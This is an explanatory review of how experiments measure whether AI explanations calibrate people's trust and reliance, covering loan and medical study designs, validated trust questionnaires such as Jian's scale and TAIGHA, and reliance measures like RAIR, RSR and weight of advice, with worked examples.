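# Measuring whether explanations give people the right amount of trust in an AI system

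## What an explanation study tries to find out

An explanation study is an experiment in which people use advice from an AI system, sometimes with an explanation and sometimes without one. Researchers want to learn whether the explanation changes how much people trust the system and whether it helps them use the advice well. The systems range from loan-scoring models and skin-cancer classifiers to chatbots that answer general questions. Much of the work belongs to explainable AI, the branch of computer science that builds methods for showing why a system gave its output. Its vocabulary comes largely from older research on how pilots, ship crews and factory operators work with automation.

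That older research dealt with both too much trust and too little. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Explanations might help with both problems, but researchers have mostly focused on too little trust. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, surveyed the field and found that many studies assume, openly or tacitly, that explaining a system will raise trust in it. But an explanation can also reveal that a prediction is wrong, in which case trust should fall.

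### One participant's session

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, ran a common type of study session with 306 people. Each participant answered some background questions, worked through a practice example and then judged ten loan applicants. For each applicant, the participant saw eleven facts, including income, loan amount and credit history. They marked the applicant as credit worthy or not, picked the three facts that mattered most and rated their own confidence. They then saw the AI's verdict and could keep or change their answer. After the last applicant, they filled in questionnaires, rating the system's reliability and predictability, and their own trust in it, on five-point scales.

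Researchers randomly assign people to see the AI system's verdict alone or with some form of explanation. In one study, a group of 61 people saw only the verdict, another group also got a dashboard of explanations, and three more groups got explanations through different chat interfaces.

This is a two-step design because participants record their own answer before they see the advice. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, ran a one-step version in which 288 people saw the applicant and the AI's advice together and then decided once. In *Trust in Transparency* (2025), participants play the applicant instead. They enter an age, an income and a loan amount, and receive an approval or a refusal. Researchers can ask these participants to rate their trust, but have much less behaviour to observe because the participants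 make no lending decision.

Explanations differ a good deal in what they contain. For a refused applicant, the common kinds would look like this:

- A feature-importance explanation shows, usually as a bar chart, how strongly each fact pushed the AI towards approval or refusal.
- A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the application that would have reversed the verdict, such as a smaller loan.
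- An example-based explanation lists the most similar past applications, with the AI's verdict on each.
- A rule-based explanation states an if-then rule that covers this applicant and nearly always yields the same verdict.
- A written rationale argues in prose that refusal is the right answer.
- An interactive query lets the participant ask for what they want to know, for instance what the verdict would be if the applicant earned more.

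Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, give written explanations for their answers by default. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that these explanations give reasons why the answer is correct, which may not be the reasons why the model produced it.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The session records the participant's questionnaire answers about the system and what the participant did with its advice. Neither is quite the same as trust, which Lee and See define as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help achieve one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one is vulnerable. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as the most widely used definition in research on trust in AI.

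Vulnerability means that the person stands to lose something. A loan officer does, since the applicant may default. An online volunteer does not, unless the researchers arrange it, and so Cau and Spano paid a bonus for correct decisions. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, take a hard line here: where there is no risk there is no trust, and asking people whether they trust a model on some trivial task measures nothing of the kind. (Whether small bonuses meet that standard is a fair question. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, paid 25 cents per correct judgement.)

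Reported trust is what people say about their trust on a questionnaire or rating scale, while reliance is what they do with the advice, mainly whether they follow it. The two are often correlated, but in Lee and See's words trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, adds the reverse case, in which people have to rely on a system they trust little.

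A system's trustworthiness is how good it actually is at its task, regardless of what people think of it. In He and colleagues' loan task, for example, the AI was right 70% of the time. A system is always trustworthy for something in particular, which Jacovi and colleagues call a contract. A credit model may be trustworthy for accuracy but not for treating racial groups alike.

Calibration is the match between people's trust or reliance and the system's trustworthiness. It can fail through over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, or under-reliance, which is rejecting right advice. Both can occur even when reliance matches the system's accuracy on average. Suppose a system is right in 70 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and a person accepts 70 of its verdicts, picked at random. On average, the person accepts 49 right verdicts and 21 wrong ones, and rejects 21 right and 9 wrong. That makes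 58 correct decisions, compared with 70 if the person had accepted every verdict. The person accepts as many verdicts as the system gets right, but does worse because the acceptances are unrelated to which verdicts are right. Raees and Papangelis therefore reserve "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference.

Trust can also match a system's trustworthiness by luck, so Jacovi and colleagues look at what causes the trust. They call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it and unwarranted when something else does. Their example is a polished interface. Well-funded developers often build both a good model and a polished interface, so the two tend to occur together. But a user who trusts the system because of its interface would keep trusting it if the model got worse and the interface stayed the same. That user's trust is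 unwarranted even if the model is excellent and the user never comes to harm. Distrust is likewise warranted when the system's real failings cause it, and a good explanation of a bad system should produce some warranted distrust.

Based on this definition, researchers can measure trust, change the system's real quality (by handicapping it, say, or swapping in a perfect one), and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a similar test, which measures reliance instead of trust, as typical in the field.

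### Why a rise in trust is not yet good news

Kim and colleagues gave 308 people hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, along with answers from a fictitious chatbot that was right half the time. Some answers came with a written rationale. When the chatbot gave no links to sources, the rationale raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. It also made people more confident in their final answers, by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale when the chatbot was right and 0.55 points when it was wrong.

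Whether this increase in agreement is good depends on how often the chatbot is right. If the same rates held for other systems, rationales would raise the share of correct final answers by about 9 percentage points with a system that is right 90% of the time (0.9 × 11.0 − 0.1 × 4.6), and lower it by about 3 points with one that is right 10% of the time (0.1 × 11.0 − 0.9 × 4.6). The break-even point is near 30% accuracy if all mistakes are equally bad. If acting on a wrong answer does much more harm than passing up a right one, the system has to be considerably more accurate than that for more agreement to help.

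An explanation can also help people without changing average acceptance, and a researcher who looks only at the average would miss the benefit. Palod and colleagues asked people to judge an AI's answers to difficult science and mathematics exam problems. Half of the answers were correct. People who saw only the answers accepted 57.3% of them, and so did people who also saw arguments for and against each answer. But the second group accepted more of the right answers (67.7% against 60.9%) and fewer of the wrong ones (about 47% against 54%). A third group, who saw the answers with only arguments in favour, accepted more of both, 66.0% overall. These figures are uncertain because each group had only 25 people.

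Some increases in trust are justified. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), participants chose the more trustworthy of two responses, one of which was objectively better. Explanations made them more likely to choose the better one, though clear writing and their prior knowledge also influenced the choice.

### The statistics in brief

The results of He and colleagues illustrate most of the statistical terms these studies use. The mean is the ordinary average. The mean agreement rate (the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice) was 0.74 for participants who saw no explanations and 0.86 for participants with the dashboard.

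The standard deviation measures how far people's scores typically are from the mean. It was 0.17 in both groups. If scores follow a bell-shaped curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean, but scores in this field often don't follow that curve. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. In the group without explanations, it had a mean of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.34. Since nobody can score below zero, a spread that wide means that some people seldom or never switched and others switched most of the time.

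A confidence interval puts a range around an estimate. Researchers usually report the 95% interval, which comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. For a mean it is roughly

mean ± 1.96 × standard deviation / √(number of people).

With 61 people in each group, the intervals are 0.70 to 0.78 without explanations and 0.82 to 0.90 with the dashboard. The interval for the difference of 0.12 is about 0.06 to 0.18.

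A difference is conventionally called statistically significant if one at least as large would arise less than 5% of the time when explanations had no effect (p < 0.05). Every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, so careful researchers use a stricter threshold when they run several. Cau and Spano divided it by five and required 0.01. In He and colleagues' data, the differences in agreement among the groups were significant by a wide margin (p < 0.001). The accuracy of people's final decisions ranged from 0.62 without explanations to 0.67 with the best of the chat interfaces, but this difference narrowly missed even the conventional threshold (p = 0.059). The study may have been too small to detect an effect, so this result does not show that explanations left accuracy unchanged.

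Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposed) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (exactly in step). In He and colleagues' study, trust correlated positively with over-reliance, meaning that participants who reported more trust also tended to accept more wrong advice. Even a high correlation doesn't establish the cause, as in the earlier example of handsome screens and good models.

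### From a click to a claim about calibration

A researcher who wants to report that an explanation improved the calibration of people's trust has to infer this from ratings on a scale and clicks on a button. That inference can fail at several points.

A rating is evidence of trust only if the question measures trust rather than a similar attitude. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people rated an AI's predictions about skin lesions and found it hard to separate their trust in a prediction from their guess at its accuracy. Some questionnaires separate trust from similar attitudes better than others.

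Clicking "approve" doesn't show that someone relied on the AI, because they may have already decided to approve the loan. In He and colleagues' study, the group without explanations agreed with the AI in 74% of final decisions, but switched to its answer in only 31% of the cases where they had initially disagreed. A one-step design, which doesn't record initial decisions, can measure only agreement.

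The next step is to establish that the explanation caused the difference between groups. Random assignment means that something about the interface caused it, but interfaces can differ in more than the information they provide. In He and colleagues' study, participants without explanations spent 22 minutes on average, those with the dashboard 34, and those with a chat assistant built on a language model 62. Any increase in trust after an hour of conversation may come partly from the conversation itself, regardless of what it revealed about the loan model.

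Researchers also have to decide which measure of the system's accuracy to compare participants' trust with. Cau and Spano told participants that their AI was 83% accurate, which was true on the test data, but deliberately showed them eight cases of which it got five right, or 62.5%. A participant who estimated the system's accuracy at 83% would match the stated figure but overestimate its accuracy on the cases shown. Either benchmark is defensible if the researchers choose it before seeing the results.

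People's trust in a system may match its accuracy by coincidence. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people conversed repeatedly with an AI adviser. When participants received no feedback on the right answers, an adviser that had been wrong on every previous trial persuaded them as well as one that had always been right. They adjusted only when they got that feedback. Participants who never learn the right answers have little to judge the system by except the explanation and what they already know. If their trust matches the system's accuracy, the researcher has to repeat the study with a better or worse system to find out whether the accuracy influenced their trust.

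## Measuring trust with questionnaires

Trust is an attitude, so most researchers measure it by asking people. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI rely on questionnaires. The questionnaires vary widely, and on some, an explanation can raise the trust score without making anyone more trusting.

### A single question, a home-made scale or a validated one

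The simplest questionnaire is a single question. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants read answers to medical questions and rated their agreement with "The given response is trustworthy" from 1 to 5. A question this short can be asked after every case, which gives researchers case-by-case ratings. But the ratings are hard to interpret, because one participant may take "trustworthy" to mean accurate and another may take it to mean well intentioned. An accidental click also counts as much as a considered answer.

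Averaging the answers to several questions partly cancels out errors in individual answers. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, cite a review that counted 30 scales for trust in automation but found that researchers mostly used custom measures, many with only one question. A custom scale may be good, but usually nobody has checked, and readers can't compare its scores with those from other studies.

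A validated scale is a questionnaire that researchers have tested to check whether its questions belong together and whether they measure trust. It is the better default for measuring overall trust at the end of a session. However, the validation covers only the wording and setting that were tested, and most well-known scales come from research on automation, not AI.

### The main scales

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used scale in 2000, after grouping words that people associate with trust in machines. Researchers call this same scale the Trust in Automation Scale, the Trust between People and Automation scale or the Trust in Automated Systems Survey. Participants rate twelve statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable"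 and "I can trust the system."

*Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) offers a shorter trust scale for explanation studies. Its items cover how confident the user is in the tool, how predictable and reliable its outputs are, how quickly it works and whether the user is wary of it. The paper also contains a separate scale for satisfaction with explanations, which researchers sometimes confuse with the trust scale.

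Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire (2019) is longer, with 19 items in six dimensions, only one of which is trust itself. The others include the system's reliability, how well people understand and can predict it, and the intentions of its developers. CleverX's *How to measure user trust in AI systems*, a vendor's guide for product teams, lists the questionnaire among the most widely used validated scales.

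Newer scales are more specific. Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2025), in *Human and AI Trust*, developed 16 items for people without expertise, using medical AI as the test case. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, present a narrower scale that measures trust in one piece of health advice. They object that most existing scales measure the user's judgement of how trustworthy a system is, whereas trust is the user's own state. They also doubt that a patient can sensibly answer whether a chatbot "behaves in an underhanded manner", as Jian's scale requires. TAIGHA has five trust items, such as "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice", and five distrust items, such as "I feel tense about taking the AI's advice into account."

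### How researchers validate a scale

Kopka and colleagues followed most of the usual steps to develop TAIGHA. They had a language model write 60 candidate items from a definition of trust and distrust, and software removed near-duplicates and unstable items, leaving 28. Ten experts judged whether each item was relevant, and the researchers kept the ten items that at least nine experts approved. Thirty members of the public checked that the wording was clear. Finally, 385 people read a medical case, decided how urgently the patient needed care, saw an AI's advice, decided again and filled in the scale.

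Reliability is the consistency of the answers. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which in its simplest form depends only on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

TAIGHA's five trust items have an average correlation of 0.75 with each other, which gives a Cronbach's alpha of (5 × 0.75) / (1 + 4 × 0.75), or 0.94. Scharowski and colleagues consider any alpha above 0.80 good.

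A high alpha doesn't show that a scale measures one thing. Suppose seven items measure one attitude and five measure an unrelated one, with correlations of 0.7 within each set and zero between the sets. The average correlation over all 66 pairs is 0.33, and alpha for all twelve items is still 0.85.

Researchers therefore use factor analysis, which tests how many underlying quantities, or factors, are needed to account for the correlations between items. Each item has a loading on a factor, which is roughly the correlation between the two. In an exploratory analysis, the software groups the items based on their correlations. In a confirmatory analysis, the researchers specify a grouping in advance and check how closely it fits the data. Scharowski and colleagues wanted a comparative fit index (CFI) of at least 0.95, an RMSEA below 0.06 and an SRMR of at most 0.08. The last two measure leftover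 error.

A scale has convergent validity if it correlates with measures of related things, and discriminant validity if it doesn't simply duplicate measures of different things. Kopka and colleagues wanted correlations between 0.30 and 0.90 with related measures, since a higher correlation would make the new scale redundant, and below 0.30 with unrelated ones. TAIGHA's trust items correlated at 0.67 with Jian's scale and 0.53 with a general inclination to trust technology, but only 0.19 with how smoothly the text read and 0.13 with belief in one's own abilities.

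The scale should also predict whether people follow the AI's advice. Among the 146 people who initially disagreed with the AI, TAIGHA trust correlated at 0.35 with switching to its advice, compared with 0.24 for Jian's scale. This may be an advantage of asking about the specific use, as Kopka and colleagues conclude, but the 95% intervals overlap widely (0.20 to 0.49 and 0.09 to 0.39), and both correlations are modest.

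### Two tests of the same twelve items

Scharowski and colleagues tested Jian's scale on 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, with a trustworthy AI in one video and an untrustworthy AI in the other. The trustworthy car drove safely through a city, while the untrustworthy one appeared not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. The trustworthy chatbot answered correctly that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, and the untrustworthy one answered that 50 is bigger than 5,000. After each video, participants rated the scale's twelve items, with "system" changed to "AI".

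Jian and colleagues had treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one line, because in their data the two correlated at −0.95 or stronger. A one-factor model fitted the new data badly, with a CFI of 0.887, an RMSEA of 0.157 and an SRMR of 0.085. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust did much better (0.952, 0.103 and 0.051), although its RMSEA was still well above the researchers' own limit. Alpha was 0.94 for the trust items and 0.88 for the distrust items. Both scores, on the seven-point scale, followed the quality of the AI:

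| Video | Mean trust | Mean distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, trustworthy | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Chatbot, untrustworthy | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Car, trustworthy | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Car, untrustworthy | 2.06 | 4.95 |

These differences are very large, as they should be given the videos. They don't show that the scale can detect the much smaller change that a bar chart of loan factors might produce. Participants also just watched the AI and never had to decide whether to follow it.

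Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70 over all the ratings. Part of that correlation comes from pooling ratings of good and bad systems, since a bad system both lowers trust and raises distrust. The published means and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video, which is the more relevant figure for an explanation study where everybody uses the same AI.

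McGrath and colleagues tested the scale with short written stories instead of videos. In one study, 270 people read about a self-driving car, a phone-plan assistant or a medical app that had worked well or badly. In another, 270 people read about systems that had treated the user honestly or dishonestly, for example by putting sponsored phone plans at the top of the list. Trust was much higher for the better system in every comparison. Trust in the medical app, for instance, averaged 4.66 when it worked well and 2.66 when it didn't.

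Their factor analyses also favoured two factors, with a CFI of 0.96 and an RMSEA of 0.09 in the second study. Yet they kept a single score over all twelve items because the scale's high alpha (0.94) suggested that the items measured a similar construct. They added that the two factors might come from the wording of the items or both belong to a broader kind of trust. The high alpha is weak evidence for a single score, since even two unrelated sets of items can produce one. The possibility of a broader kind of trust is a better argument, and neither team's results rule it out.

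In both studies, the item "I am familiar with the system" fits poorly with the rest of the scale. In Scharowski and colleagues' data, its loading on the trust factor was 0.49, while the best items reached about 0.95. In McGrath and colleagues' data, it had the weakest correlation with the total score.

McGrath and colleagues also extracted a three-item version, which measures how confident people are in the system, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. In two further studies with about 180 people each, it distinguished good systems from bad ones at least as well as the full scale. It is short enough to use several times in a session. But all three items come from the favourable half of the full scale, so it can't measure distrust if distrust is separate from trust.

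### Is distrust a separate thing?

Scharowski and Perrig (2023), in *Distrust in (X)AI*, trace the case for separating distrust from trust to the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who argued that trust is calm and lets people take risks, while distrust is emotionally charged and makes them protect themselves. The management scholar Roy Lewicki and colleagues added that a person can have high levels of both, because people trust each other for some things and not for others. This fits general-purpose AI well, since a user may trust a chatbot to write an email and distrust it on chess. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) argues that distrust is sometimes desirable, for instance to protect human autonomy, so researchers shouldn't treat it merely as a lack of trust.

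Schoorman and colleagues replied that if trust and distrust are opposites, little is gained by treating them as separate, and that researchers who claimed to measure distrust had only reworded trust questions negatively. Negative wording can itself create a second factor. Some participants stop reading closely and give every item the same number, so they agree with both "reliable" and "deceptive". Scharowski and Perrig cite a finding that the factors can be distorted if just 10% of participants are careless. Careful participants can have a similar effect, because people without a strong opinion tend to choose middling answers to both kinds of item, and some understand a negative word differently from the way the researchers meant it. Usability researchers met this problem with the System Usability Scale, whose items split into a positive and a negative factor. Two of these researchers still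 recommended treating it as one scale.

Scharowski and colleagues removed participants who failed attention checks, which deals with some of the careless answers. They also cite correlations with emotions as evidence that distrust is not just trust reversed. If it were, a feeling's correlations with trust and distrust should be the same size. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, and negative feelings at 0.46 with distrust but −0.32 with trust. However, a habit of giving high ratings to everything would produce the same pattern, because it strengthens positive correlations and weakens negative ones.

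TAIGHA also leaves open whether trust and distrust are separate. Two factors fitted its data better than one, but they correlated at −0.84, and the researchers had generated the items from a two-factor theory. One trust item is about feeling "comfortable" following the advice and one distrust item is about feeling "uncomfortable" with it, which is the kind of reversal that Schoorman and colleagues complained about. A better test would include negatively worded trust items and positively worded distrust items, then check whether the items group by meaning or by wording.

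Scoring depends on whether trust and distrust are treated as one factor or two. Researchers who treat them as one factor reverse the five unfavourable items of Jian's scale (a 2 becomes a 6) and average all twelve. Those who treat them as two average items 6 to 12 for trust and items 1 to 5, unreversed, for distrust. Suppose a newcomer who knows nothing about a system gives every item a 2, while an experienced user who has seen it do both well and badly gives the trust items a 5 and the distrust items a 6. Their single scores are nearly the same, 3.67 and 3.75. An explanation that shows both where a system works and where it fails could therefore shift a newcomer's answers to those of the experienced user with almost no change in the single score.

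Reporting two scores is therefore safer, even for a researcher who suspects that the second factor is an artefact, because readers can combine the scores later but can't recover them from a single published score. However, a change in the distrust score alone doesn't prove that distrust is a separate attitude.

### What goes wrong when explanations enter

Some items in trust questionnaires measure understanding or predictability, which explanations are supposed to improve. Körber's questionnaire includes items on whether the user could understand why things happened, and Hoffman and colleagues' trust scale has one on predictable outputs. A decent explanation raises such ratings almost by definition, even if it reveals that the system always refuses loans for a bad reason. People would then understand and predict the system better, but they should trust it less. Participants in He and colleagues'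 loan study rated predictability and trust separately, so readers can see whether the two ratings moved together.

The overlap is worst when researchers build a trust score from questions about the explanation. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* (2022), a study of symptom-checker apps, based its trust scale on Hoffman and colleagues' explanation satisfaction scale. The study's scale had three questions each on faith in the system, willingness to act on the explanation, satisfaction with the explanation and comprehension of it. If the twelve questions count equally, an explanation that raises satisfaction and comprehension by one point each, without changing faith or willingness to act, raises the trust score by half a point.

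An explanation can even raise satisfaction while lowering trust. One item in the satisfaction scale is about whether the explanation shows how accurate the tool is. A user who learns from an explanation that the tool is usually wrong should agree strongly with that item.

Rewording a validated questionnaire can change what it measures. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify the validated questionnaires they use, and few then test the new version. Even replacing "system" with "AI" may affect the answers, because people judge the same technology differently depending on whether it is called "AI" or an "algorithm". Larger changes can produce items that make little sense. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) adapted a scale for online legal advice to AI assistants such as ChatGPT. In one item, participants rated whether they would use "the hospital/clinic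 backing these technologies". No hospital or clinic backs ChatGPT, so it's hard to know how to interpret their answers. In an explanation study, rewording is most harmful when it differs between groups. If one group is asked about "the AI" and another about "the AI and its explanations", they are rating different things.

A good impression can also spread from one rating to the next, which psychologists call the halo effect. A participant who enjoyed an attractive dashboard may rate the system as more reliable, honest and secure without having learned anything about those qualities. This may have happened in McGrath and colleagues' study. Ratings of "I can trust the AI assistant" (or whichever system the story described) correlated at 0.81 to 0.92 with stated intentions to follow its recommendations, which participants gave on the same kind of scale minutes later. In Kopka and colleagues'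 study, Jian's scale correlated at only 0.24 with actual switching. Part of the gap is statistical, because a yes-or-no act correlates less strongly with other measures than a seven-point rating does, but part may come from people keeping their ratings consistent.

The halo effect has limits, as TAIGHA's low correlation with reading flow suggests. Researchers can test for it directly by including an item that the explanation should not affect, such as the speed item in Hoffman and colleagues' trust scale. If participants who see explanations also rate the system as faster, when it took equally long for everyone, at least some of the rise in their trust ratings probably comes from general goodwill toward the system.

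### Does asking about trust change what people do?

Rating a system's honesty twelve times might make people warier of it, or might commit them to a view they then act on. Psychologists have found such question-behaviour effects in other settings. If they also occur with trust questionnaires, researchers who measure trust midway through a session would distort their data on reliance.

In *Questioning trust in AI research*, Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) tested whether the timing and length of a trust questionnaire affect how people make decisions with an AI. The 149 participants judged patterns of geometric shapes with an AI's help, and filled in a short or long questionnaire before either the first or the second block of decisions. Neither timing nor length affected how often people agreed with the AI or how long they took. Agreement matched the reliability that the researchers had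 told participants to expect, and had little to do with the trust they reported.

This is evidence against a large effect, but the study could have missed a small one. With 149 people split into two halves, the estimated difference between the halves has a margin of error of about a third of a standard deviation. The participants were also judging abstract shapes, and a patient asked whether a medical system might cause harm could plausibly keep thinking about the question for longer.

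### Choosing, placing, scoring and reporting a scale

1. Decide what people are supposed to trust. Jian's scale suits a whole system and TAIGHA a single piece of health advice. McGrath and colleagues' three items suit repeated measurement, and a single question is defensible only where nothing longer fits.

2. Read each item and imagine a participant whose explanation has just revealed that the system is bad. If that person would still give a higher rating because of the explanation, report the item separately, as a measure of understanding. Publish the standard score as well, so that others can compare it with theirs.

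3. Use identical wording in every group, including the group without explanations. Change nothing except the name of the system, and try the result on a few people before the study.

4. Put the trust scale after the last decision and before participants learn how well they did. Questions about the explanation come after it, so that they don't colour the trust ratings. If the study needs a rating midway, leave a random share of participants unasked and compare their later decisions with everyone else's.

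5. Include an attention check, such as an item that instructs people to choose a particular number, and fix the rule for excluding participants in advance.

6. Write down the scoring before collecting data. For Jian's scale, the main analysis should use separate trust and distrust scores, with the twelve-item average as a secondary result for comparison with older studies.

7. Calculate alpha for each score, and the correlation between trust and distrust within each group. A confirmatory factor analysis needs about 300 people at the very least, so a smaller study has to borrow its evidence from validation studies in similar settings.

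8. Report the exact items, every change to them, the number of people excluded, and each group's mean, standard deviation and confidence interval in scale points. Add the averages for individual items, which let a reader see whether a rise in "trust" came from "I can trust the system" or from "I am familiar with the system."

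## Measuring reliance from people's decisions

What people say about a system only loosely predicts what they do with its advice, so researchers also measure reliance from people's decisions. For each case, they know the AI's advice, the correct answer, the person's final answer and, in a two-step design, the person's answer before seeing the advice. These can be combined into many different measures of reliance, and the same person can look badly over-reliant or fairly sensible depending on which cases the measure counts.

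### One person, twenty decisions

Suppose a loan officer decides whether to approve or refuse each of 20 applicants, first alone and then after seeing the AI's advice. The AI is right about 14 applicants. The officer's first answer is right for 8 of those, and she switches to the AI's answer for 4 of the other 6. The AI is wrong about the remaining 6. Her first answer is right for 3 of those, but she switches to the AI's wrong answer for 2 of the 3. For the last 3, her first answer is wrong in the same way as the AI's, and she keeps it.

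The last two measures in this table, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023).

| Measure | Formula | The officer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | final answers that match the advice / all cases | 17/20 |
| Switch rate | switches to the AI's answer / initial disagreements | 6/9 |
| Over-reliance | wrong advice accepted / wrong advice given | 5/6 |
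| Under-reliance | right advice rejected / right advice given | 2/14 |
| RAIR | switches to the AI / cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right | 4/6 |
| RSR | own answers kept / cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong | 1/3 |

The officer's accuracy rose from 11/20 to 13/20 with the AI's advice, but she would have scored 14/20 by always following it. She switched to the AI's answer at the same rate when it was right (4 of 6 times) as when it was wrong (2 of 3), so she showed no ability to tell good advice from bad. Her accuracy rose only because the AI was right in 6 of their 9 disagreements. Switching at random in two thirds of the disagreements would give the same accuracy on average.

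Something similar may have happened in an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI's advice drew on more than one kind of data. Explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. There was no evidence that explanations affected people's responses to right and wrong advice differently.

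### What each measure misses

The officer agreed with the AI on 17 of 20 applicants, but she had already agreed with it on 11 of them before seeing its advice, so the advice produced only 6 of the agreements. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) applied a range of measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the AI's effect on decisions varied a lot between the studies. In the MRI study, the odds that clinicians kept a wrong answer despite correct advice were about seven times the odds that they switched to the right one.

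Measures of over-reliance have the same problem. The officer accepted wrong advice 5 times, but in 3 of those cases she had already made the same mistake before seeing the advice. In the other 2, she changed a right answer to match the AI's wrong one. A researcher would count all 5 cases to find out how many bad loans get through, but only the last 2 to find out whether the AI misled her.

Some researchers therefore count only those 2 cases, but they divide by different totals. Schemmer and colleagues define over-reliance as giving up a right answer to follow wrong advice, which the officer did in 2 of the 3 cases where it was possible (67%). The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the same 2 cases by all 9 initial disagreements (22%). The officer's over-reliance is 83%, 67% or 22% depending on the formula, so readers can't compare two published figures without checking the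 formulas.

Under-reliance can look misleadingly low for a similar reason. The officer rejected only 2 of 14 correct recommendations, but 8 of those 14 agreed with what she already thought. She rejected 2 of the 6 that contradicted her, or a third.

The switch rate leaves out initial agreement, but it doesn't distinguish good switches from bad ones.

Researchers need to report both relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) because they measure different things. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw example-based explanations had a higher RAIR than people who saw feature-based ones (by 0.3% to 32.9%, a 99% interval), but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanations (by 1.0% to 24.6%, a 95% interval). Reporting only the first result would have made the example-based explanations look like a clear success.

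A person who ignores all advice has an RSR of 1, so a high RSR isn't by itself evidence of good judgement. It is more useful to compare RAIR, the rate of switching to right advice, with 1 − RSR, the rate of switching to wrong advice. If the two rates are equal, as they are for the officer, the person isn't telling right advice from wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and gave them AI advice that was right half the time. About half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI most. The highlights raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, which was borderline significant (p = 0.05), while RSR fell slightly, from 71.9% to 69.5% (p = 0.54). Reported trust was nearly the same in both groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7.

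When advice contradicted them, people in the group without highlights switched to it 29.6% of the time if it was right and 28.1% of the time if it was wrong. They mostly kept their own answers either way, so the researchers seem mistaken in taking the group's RSR of 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With highlights, the rates were 38.9% and 30.6%. The gap between the rates was therefore about 7 points wider, which may reflect a real improvement in judgement. It may also be chance, because the published test statistics imply a 95% interval of roughly −5 to 19 points if RAIR and RSR vary independently.

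RAIR and RSR leave out every case in which the person and the AI initially agree, which is 11 of the officer's 20 cases. Schemmer and colleagues argue that when the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the person's final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whom the person relied on, and that correcting a shared mistake is better described as collaboration than reliance. This is reasonable for measuring reliance, but it means the measures don't count the benefit of an explanation so implausible that the officer notices a mistake she and the AI have both made.

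RAIR and RSR can be based on very little data. The officer's RSR uses only three cases, and a person whose first answers are all right has no RAIR. Campagner and colleagues point out that such rates tend to have wide confidence intervals because they use only part of the sample. Researchers should report how many cases each rate is based on, and say before the study how they will treat people who have no cases for a rate.

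### Answers on a scale

When the answer is a number, such as an applicant's risk of default, people can move part of the way towards the advice. The usual measure is

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|.

If the officer first estimates a risk of 20%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 30%, her weight of advice is 10/40, or 0.25. A value of 0 means that she didn't move and a value of 1 that she adopted the advice completely. (Raees and Papangelis's appendix has this fraction upside down.)

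Like the switch rate, weight of advice doesn't show whether changing the estimate was a good idea. If the true risk was 15%, the officer's estimate got worse. The absolute values also hide the direction of the change, because a final estimate of 10% would give 0.25 as well. Leaving them out is safer, because a move away from the advice then gives a negative number.

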